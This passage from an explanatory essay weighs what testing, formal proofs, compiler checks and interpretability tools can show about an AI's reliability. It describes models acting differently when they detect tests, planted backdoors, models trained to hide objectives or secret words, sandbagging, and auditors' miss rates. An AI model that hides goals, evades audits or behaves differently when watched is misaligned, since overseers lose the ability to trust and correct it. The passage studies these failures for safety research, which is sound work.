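If the model gets no information about whether it is being tested, it must behave the same way in tests and in real use. But to guarantee a difference of no more than 10 percentage points, *I*, the amount of that information, must be at most 0.005. A claim of 99.9% reliability would need a difference of no more than a tenth of a point, which requires *I* to be at most 0.0000005. The questions count as information too. If people ask about tails in real use and the tests never mention them, the model can tell from the subject alone that it is not being tested.

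Santos-Grueiro notes that tests remain useful for finding faults and measuring ability, and that good behaviour in a test is not evidence of deception. The theorem also does not establish how probable the bad model is, so a builder with good reason to think it improbable can still think so. To answer the objection that training would favour simpler models without such a switch, he used about 1,500 examples to train a small language model to respond one way when its instructions announced an evaluation and another way when they did not. This shows that a network can easily learn a switch that someone deliberately teaches it, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The switch worked perfectly with the original announcements, but when he reworded them, the model gave the intended response only 15.9% of the time.

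### Keeping a test useful

The standard remedy for lucky winners is a held-out test, which plays no part in choosing or training the AI. In the earlier example, the winner of 1,000 candidates scored 4.6. On a second test with fresh errors, it would score about 2.3 on average, which is its true quality, because the luck doesn't carry over. But questions kept in reserve can't be used to improve the AI, and reusing them can make the second test part of the selection. This happens when a builder rejects the winner for failing the second test, tries the runner-up, and continues until a candidate passes. A held-out test also repeats any mistake it shares with the original. If the same graders wrote both tests and overlook the same problem, the score may not drop at all.

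Testers can keep changing the questions, which makes them harder to prepare for. But new questions are expensive to write and mark, and scores from different years are no longer comparable. A new question also doesn't help if it still looks like a test question. Real user requests look the most natural, but using them raises privacy problems, and often nobody knows the right answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving an AI the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and reporting the difference. An average would hide the difference, because an AI that is always right in tests and always wrong in use would score the same as one that is right half the time in both. The difference can also reverse a conclusion. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%, but other evidence suggests that it misbehaves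 20 percentage points more often in real use. The true rate would then be 25%, which is above the limit. The method roughly doubles the work, and it can't be applied to tasks that exist only as tests.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internals, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers would have to share some of their most valuable secrets. The instruments are also not yet good enough to establish whether a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol whenever it recognised a test, and none of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict from its internal activity when the symbol would appear.

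Even very good instruments will stay informative only if developers don't train on what they show. This is the hardest remedy to accept, because it means finding a flaw and not using the finding to remove it. A developer can partly avoid this by dividing the reviewers into two teams, repairing whatever the first team finds and keeping the second for the end. Suppose the first team misses ten flaws and the second can see five of them. The second team's report will list those five, and the developer will learn that a clean report from the first team did not mean the AI was sound. If the developer repairs those five as well, both teams will report that the AI is clean, but it will still have the five flaws that neither team can see.

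## What can be proved from the source code?

Code review can miss flaws that reviewers don't know to look for, and testing can miss flaws that the test questions don't trigger. A mathematical proof can avoid both problems because it can cover every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof that a program meets its specification. If Yudkowsky's builder could prove in this way that the AI reasons correctly about everything, the proof would rule out a flaw about tails along with all the others. The commenter who suspected such a flaw put "proven" in quotation marks, and a good deal of mathematics justifies doubt that such a proof is possible.

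### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No general method can predict what every program will do. Alan Turing showed this in 1936 for one of the simplest predictions, whether a program will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a program D can read the text of any program, together with an input for it, and always predict correctly whether that program will stop or run for ever. We can then write a program G that reads a program's text and uses D to predict what that program does when its input is its own text. G then enters an endless loop if D predicts that the program stops, and stops if D predicts that it runs for ever. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so no such D can exist.

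The same problem affects predictions about a program's answers. Suppose a method could always decide whether a program will ever print "People have tails". For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that silently runs M on that input and then prints the sentence. The new program prints it if and only if M stops, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

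In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property is one that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For the proof, suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Pick a program S that has the property. For any program M and any input, build a new program that first runs M on that input without giving any output, and then behaves exactly like S. If M stops, the new program has the property. If M runs for ever, the new program never answers and so lacks it. An algorithm that could decide the property could therefore decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do for every program and input.

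Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, so no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever defend a conclusion that its evidence contradicts. The theorem does not apply to properties of the text itself. For example, the builder can find out whether the code contains a routine named "rationalise" by searching for the word.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that always finishes and is right about every program. A method may still decide some cases and give up on others, and a mathematician may still prove something about one particular program. That can be hard even for a program of a few lines. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The safe will stay closed exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable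 to prove or disprove since 1742. Running the program for a million steps reveals no such number. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle here, since somebody may still prove the conjecture.

A cautious examiner could approve only programs that come with a proof. This would keep out every bad program but also reject some good ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any fixed set of sound rules fails to prove some good program that is only slightly longer than the rules. This is a serious problem for someone who has to judge any program that strangers submit. Yudkowsky's builder has to judge only one AI, though, and could have written that AI with the proof in mind.

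### Proofs about particular programs

The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Very few projects have the resources for that much work.

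AI has since made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a language model can write them even though it makes mistakes, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the model.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described the largest demonstration so far. Over a few weeks, researchers at Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs share. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

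Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned 239 of the fuzz tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem establishes that the program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

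The theorems, though, apply only to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory, on one type of processor. EconoTimes adds that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a library for reading image files could turn every picture upside down without violating a theorem about crashes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

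Somebody could prove a similar theorem about the source code of a modern AI, but the builder would learn very little from it, because that code mostly just runs the weights. The theorem might establish that the code multiplies the right numbers in the right order and never crashes, but it would still hold if the same code ran a model that produces nonsense. To prove anything about the answers, a mathematician has to include all the billions of weights in the proof.

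### Does it help if the AI always stops?

Unlike an arbitrary program, a trained network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that this makes it decidable whether the network ever gives an unacceptable answer. They imagine a judge, a program that marks each answer as acceptable or not. If the input consists of *L* binary digits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a checker could run the network on every one and have the judge mark every answer.

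It is decidable only in a very weak sense, by searching through every possible input. A question of 125 characters takes about 1,000 binary digits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible inputs, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Melo and colleagues concede that the search is intractable. They suggest running the judge on each answer as it appears and substituting a harmless default for any answer it rejects. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but somebody has to write the judge, which for tails is as hard as marking the AI's answers by hand.

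Loops can also remove the guarantee that the system stops. A language model runs its network again for each new piece of text until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Developers set a maximum length in case it never produces the marker. But an agent, a system that calls the model repeatedly to pursue a task, may have no overall limit, and then Rice's theorem applies again. Melo and colleagues therefore want every such system to contain something like a counter that eventually forces it to stop.

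Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that these limits also apply to finite systems. He relies mainly on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a family with the relation "is a parent of". According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure, or even produce a complete list of them.

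The proof represents a program's whole history as a finite structure, a grid in which each row records the contents of the computer's memory at one moment. For any program M, we can write a logical statement requiring that the top row be M's starting state, that each row follow from the one above by M's rules, and that M have stopped in some row. A finite grid can satisfy this statement only if M stops. If M never stops, the statement is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. Someone with a complete list of the statements true in every finite structure could therefore run M while checking the list for this negation. Eventually either M would stop or the negation would appear, which would solve the halting problem.

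Gumbau Mezquita applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to AI by arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every finite configuration of hardware, because a self-modifying AI might end up running on any of them. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any one fixed finite system, which is all that Melo and colleagues claimed. The theorem limits someone who wants a certificate covering finite systems of every size, so it does not limit Yudkowsky's builder, who has one AI on one computer.

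Theorems that rule out a universal verifier do not make any single yes-or-no question undecidable. The AI either will some day say falsely that people have tails or it won't, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right verdict on it. To know which program is right, the builder needs a proof about this particular AI. The theorems matter to the builder mainly because they show that no ready-made tool is certain to find such a proof.

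Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification also doesn't support the conclusion he draws from it. He considers programs that rewrite themselves according to some rule, and proves that for certain properties and rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether rewriting changes its status (having or lacking the property). He concludes that even when we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether the next version will be. But in one of his own examples, the property is that the program answers every input, and the rule makes the program ignore every input except zero. The rule always destroys the property, so anyone who knows that the present version answers every input can predict that the next version will not. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the present version has the property, but Rice's theorem already established that.

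For other rules, his conclusion is right. Suppose each new version of an AI answers question 1 the way the old version would have answered question 2. Knowing that the old version gets question 1 right doesn't help us predict whether the new one will, and no algorithm can make that prediction for every program. The builder can still deal with this by leaving the new version switched off until somebody has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a new version will already be acting while the check is under way. That is a good reason not to let an AI install its own changes, but it does not show that checking each version is impossible.

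### How long would the check take?

A much better argument against proving things about large networks is that it would take too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess. The game has a finite number of positions, so an exhaustive search could determine the best move in each, but with around 10⁴⁴ positions, nobody will ever carry it out.

If we ask only what a program does in its first million steps, we can always find out by running it for that long. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, gets the verdict before the million steps are up, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

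*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU neural networks is NP-complete. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are passing on their inputs, the network is just a linear function, which is easy to check. But *n* units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. NP-complete means, roughly, that anyone who finds an input that violates the property can quickly demonstrate the violation, but nobody knows a way to find such inputs that is fast on every network. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

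Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, can be even harder to verify. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about "unique hard attention" transformers, which use exactly one position in the text at a time instead of blending information from many. Verifying simple properties of these is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the hardest cases require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, because mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems of this kind have no fast solution. Commercial transformers do blend information, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

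All of these results concern the worst case and, as Großmann says, do not imply that every network or every property is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues went on to prove several properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations in principle, but their method could discard most of these without examining them one by one. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and found that they rarely caused the difficulties in his theorems. Those difficulties came mostly from programs designed to defeat the checker. A language model is neither random nor designed to defeat a checker, so it is hard to say which kind of program it would resemble. It is also much larger than the aircraft networks and the random programs, with billions of weights, and nobody has proved anything about the accuracy of a model that size across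 a broad subject.

### What would the proof be a proof of?

Even with unlimited resources, the builder would have to define "reasons correctly about every subject" precisely enough for a proof.

For some subjects, it is easy to specify exactly what should be proved. "Every equation the AI asserts about whole numbers is true" is an exact statement, even if nobody could prove it of a particular AI. For anatomy, the specification has to include a mathematical description of the human body to compare the AI's answers against. The builder would presumably write a description without tails. If people had tails that they could not perceive, an AI that said so would fail verification, and an AI that denied it would pass. The proof would show that the AI agrees with the builder, so it could not help on a question where the two disagree.

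The builder could instead specify how the AI should think. They might then prove that it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, or that its three redundant subsystems always vote before it answers. Both proofs would be useful, but a commenter warned in 2009 that an AI could match its design perfectly and still be dumb. It could apply Bayes' rule correctly to bad starting assumptions, or its three subsystems could vote for the same mistake.

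Even simple specifications often leave out something important. If a sorting program is only required to produce output in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Programmers know to add that the output must contain the same items as the input. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for good reasoning, and there is no way to tell when such a list is complete.

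Großmann gives an example in which the missing information may not exist yet. An AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Later, a new disease appears that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. A specification of "harmless help" that was correct in both situations would have needed to include a biological fact that nobody knew yet.

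This problem has become more prominent as proofs have become easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that verifies software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that a fully automatic run by a language model is very good at finding bugs but doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the encryption library of Signal, a messaging app. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the checker can handle, but the result rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust. Humans guided the agent that wrote specifications.

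That is a very good ratio for an encryption library, where experts have spent decades working out what security should mean. For an AI that answers questions on any subject, the part people have to trust would include a theory of every subject it might be asked about.

### Löb's theorem

Logic offers a specification that doesn't require describing the world. Suppose the AI asserts only what it can prove from certain axioms. The builder could then try to prove that whatever the AI proves is true. In 1955 the German logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that implies such a proof is impossible if the builder uses the same axioms as the AI.

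The builder would like to prove, for every statement *S*, that if *S* has a proof from the axioms, then *S* is true. According to Löb's theorem, axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove this for a particular *S* only if they can prove *S* itself.

His proof needs three facts about provability:

- If the axioms prove *A*, they also prove □*A*, because one can verify a written proof by a mechanical calculation.
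- The axioms prove that if *A* → *B* and *A* are both provable, then so is *B*.
- The axioms prove □*A* → □□*A*, which is the first fact stated inside the system.

It also needs a peculiar sentence *L* that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *S*". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic, so that the axioms prove

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow S).$$

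Now assume that the axioms prove □*S* → *S*. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The axioms prove *L* → (□*L* → *S*), from the definition of *L*. By the first fact, they also prove that this implication is provable.
2. By the second fact, if *L* is provable, then so is □*L* → *S*.
3. By the third fact, if *L* is provable, then so is □*L*. Combining this with step 2 shows that if *L* is provable, so is *S*. In symbols, □*L* → □*S*.
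4. We assumed □*S* → *S*, so □*L* → *S*.
5. But □*L* → *S* is just what *L* asserts. The axioms have therefore proved *L*, and by the first fact they prove □*L*.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give *S*.

The argument works for any *S*, including "1 = 2". If the builder's axioms proved that everything provable from them is true, they would prove □(1 = 2) → 1 = 2, and by the same argument they would prove 1 = 2. So if the builder and the AI share the same axioms, the builder can prove in general that the AI's reasoning is sound only if those axioms are inconsistent.

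This also gives an example of a harmless program that the builder cannot prove harmless. The program searches through all proofs from the axioms for a proof that 1 = 2, and announces that people have tails if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will search forever without announcing anything, but the builder cannot prove from those axioms that it will.

Axioms stronger than the AI's would help the builder. For instance, the usual axioms of set theory are enough to prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic yield only truths. But the builder then has to trust set theory, and cannot use it to prove the same about an AI that also reasons from set theory.

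Löb's theorem is less of a problem than it may seem, because a system's proof of its own soundness would be poor evidence anyway. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that they are sound, so such a proof has the same defect as Roxanne's use of her fuel gauge to check itself. The builder can also check the AI's proofs one at a time, without proving that the AI is sound in general. The theorem is a bigger problem for someone who must approve a reasoner before it has proved anything.

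Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied that situation in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people could not predict in detail what a mind much cleverer than theirs would do. An AI that designs a more capable successor is in the same position. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, so it could try to reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true. Löb's theorem rules out the last step if both AIs use the same axioms.

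If each successor used weaker axioms than its predecessor, the predecessor could prove those axioms sound, but after enough generations the axioms would have little strength left. Fallenstein and Soares also discuss what can happen if a system is able to trust equally strong successors. Suppose it has to press a button, and any day will do. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares did not expect real AI systems to act only on formal proofs, but treated such proofs as the best available model of one reasoner thinking about another in general terms.

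A more successful response uses probabilities instead of requiring certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. They proved that the algorithm comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% under that assumption. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the trust is approximate and falls short of a proof.

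This is an impressive result, but the builder can't do much with it. The guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. The result also concerns the reasoner's trust in its own beliefs about theorems, whereas the builder needs a reason to trust the AI's judgments about tail events.

### Is the text what the computer runs?

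So far, the builder has been proving things about the source code. Before a computer runs that code, a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, and the translation might not be faithful.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program can do things that appear nowhere in its source code. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code. He could then delete them from the source code, and every new copy of the compiler would still contain them. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler and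 the password program would find nothing wrong with either. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not entirely write themselves.

For ordinary software, programmers now have two good ways to deal with a suspect compiler. David Wheeler's test uses an independent compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the final product matches the suspect compiler digit for digit, the suspect compiler does what its source code specifies, unless the independent compiler contains a matching trick. The other way is to verify the machine code directly, as the proofs about the 123 libraries and about Signal do, so that the compiler no longer matters. These proofs still depend on the proof checker, an accurate description of the processor, and a chip that behaves as described.

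Yudkowsky's builder could use either method. The developers of a modern AI face a larger gap between the source code and the working system, because training, more than compiling, turns their code into something that answers questions. Wheeler's test works only if the same source code always gives the same result. Training usually begins from random numbers, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone tampered with them.

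Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of neural network can deliberately plant a flaw that no practical inspection will detect. The result gives no reason to think that accidental flaws from ordinary training are as hard to detect.

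## What can be learned from the trained weights and the written reasoning?

A modern AI's source code mostly runs the weights, so it would look the same whether or not the AI believed that people have tails. Reading the weights doesn't help much either, because training doesn't label the numbers or store each fact in its own number. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, explains that models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and that even the developers don't understand most of them.

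Researchers therefore mostly study the network as it runs. While it processes a text, it produces intermediate results called activations, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these, change them and see whether the answer changes, which gives them far more access than a neurologist has to the brain of a patient with anosognosia.

### Features and circuits

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large collection. A feature may correspond to a word, a mood or a step in an argument. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

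*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. For each prompt, it traces which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Researchers call this chain a circuit. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin".

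A traced circuit is only a hypothesis about the model, because the tracing is done on an imperfect copy built from the features. So the researchers intervened on the original. They suppressed its Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should have made no difference. (They found some of this memorised shortcut too, working alongside the two-step reasoning.)

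Their study of addition is a good reason not to simply ask a model how it reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum, using a number near 36 and a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other found only the last digit, using numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct sum. Two routes like these give the right sum as long as the estimate is off by less than five, so an estimate of 89 would have given 85.

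When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same two routes as before. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, and that its explanations imitate the ones people write. An inspector who believed the model would draw the wrong conclusion about larger sums, because carrying works for numbers of any length but a rough estimate may get worse as the numbers grow.

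The study also found some evidence of the kind the builder needs to judge whether competence at one task carries over to another. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in references to a journal called *Polymer*. In the references, the model was adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. Plain sums and references therefore use the same part of the network, which a correlation between test scores could not have established, so the model's success at the sums is evidence about its handling of the references.

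These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Turning activity into text

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of skilled work. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method whose output anyone can read. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to work out what the activation was. If its attempt is *ĥ*, training makes the average of

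$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. This removes the need for a set of correct descriptions to train on, which nobody could supply. On a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%, the method reached 60 to 80% on three Claude models.

The descriptions have already helped researchers find a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as not really an English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

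Another of their cases is closer to the builder's problem. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that, and a traced circuit supported this. The model's answer was correct, but an AI could similarly settle on tails before consulting its hundred sources, and then report that they had all confirmed it. Its internal activity might reveal this even if its report did not.

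The descriptions also contain made-up details. One, for a couplet about a rabbit, quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more often accurate than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring words. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check, not for claims about the model's thinking. They also report that the method reads one layer of the network at a time, and that in one experiment it missed the important concept when they chose a later layer. They add that some information may be impossible to put into words, and that the method takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long conversation.

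Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but it doesn't show that the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "dog" whenever the model was processing something about cats, and "cat" for dogs. The reconstructor would learn to reverse the swap, and the score would be perfect. Although the score doesn't guard against this, a swap this crude is unlikely in practice because the verbaliser starts by learning from sensible summaries and a penalty keeps its writing close to them.

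Šekrst and Geld think intervention is a better test, as in the Dallas case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this. They edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. In a similar experiment, they edited a description of which answers would earn a reward, and the model's answers changed. They concluded that the description had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state clearly affects the choice, but it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. An inspector looking for a false belief about tails would need to distinguish a belief from these alternatives.

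Some of the weaknesses are getting smaller. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbaliser read many layers at once and, at the end of training, rewarded it for true claims about the text, after which it made fewer false claims. When they gave this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is a Goodhart effect. Longer training also made the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Nothing they tried made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

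### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers test how well these tools work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known test of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score AI answers. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because one of the listed biases was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

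*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The training data helped greatly because it contained the invented study. Anthropic repeated the game with AI auditors without access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool, up from less than 3% with older ones.

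Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to disclose it. An AI auditor could question each model, usually with one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
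| Conversation and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation and an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The best tool had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, and did not look at the audited model's internal activity. The honesty adjustment did harm because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then wasted time investigating. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the auditor failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tests, and its active features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code.

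Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces of it even in conversations about something else. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used these traces to study models trained to conceal a secret word. They described in words how each model's activity differed from the original model's, and recovered the secret word in most cases. This method needs an original model for comparison, and Yudkowsky's builder has no earlier version of the AI that is known to be right about tails.

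The results are much worse for flaws that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary use. In one, Google's Gemma model misread a short program that picked a random number, and gave the range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", but the one called "max" was not the maximum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". They found this small, subject-specific flaw just by editing the question.

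They then asked whether tools that read activations would help an AI predict the effect of such edits. Three kinds of tool, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Claude Opus could guess the causes in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. This counts against the new method, though a cause is easier to guess once somebody has noticed strange behaviour, and nobody would have thought to ask about a fault that had never produced any.

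### What is a clean report worth?

If the builder's inspector looks inside the AI and finds nothing wrong, *e*, the probability of a relevant flaw, falls. The more often the inspector misses flaws, the less it falls. If *e* was 1% beforehand and the inspector misses 85% of flaws, as the auditors did in the repeated game, it falls only to about 0.85%. With a 42% miss rate, the best in AuditBench, it falls to about 0.4%. Both are far above the one in 10,000 (0.01%) at which the earlier claim had even odds.

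These figures also assume that the tools miss natural flaws as often as planted ones. Nobody knows the miss rate for a flaw about tails, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt the assumption. The researchers used several training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. How easily the tools found a quirk still depended heavily on the method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise.

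An inspector can also raise false alarms. AuditBench didn't measure these, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty models with harmless ones. The auditors classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they were allowed to retrain the models.

Even with much better tools, several explanations could still fit the same network. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared two tools that put the same activation into words, and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Both descriptions could be partly right, but an inspector with only one of the tools would not know what its description left out.

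An explanation may also hold only for the inputs people have studied. The circuit for 36 + 59 shows how the model adds those two numbers. If the model followed a rule like Kripke's "quus", which matches addition except for larger numbers, the exception could be in a different circuit that is inactive during that sum. Feature labels have the same weakness because they are based on the texts people have looked at. A feature labelled "human anatomy" might do something else in texts about tails.

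### Can knowing the mechanism beat sampling?

One of the better reasons to study a network's mechanism is that counting rare failures takes a lot of computing. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation in California, asks whether someone who understands the mechanism could estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does, using the same amount of computing.

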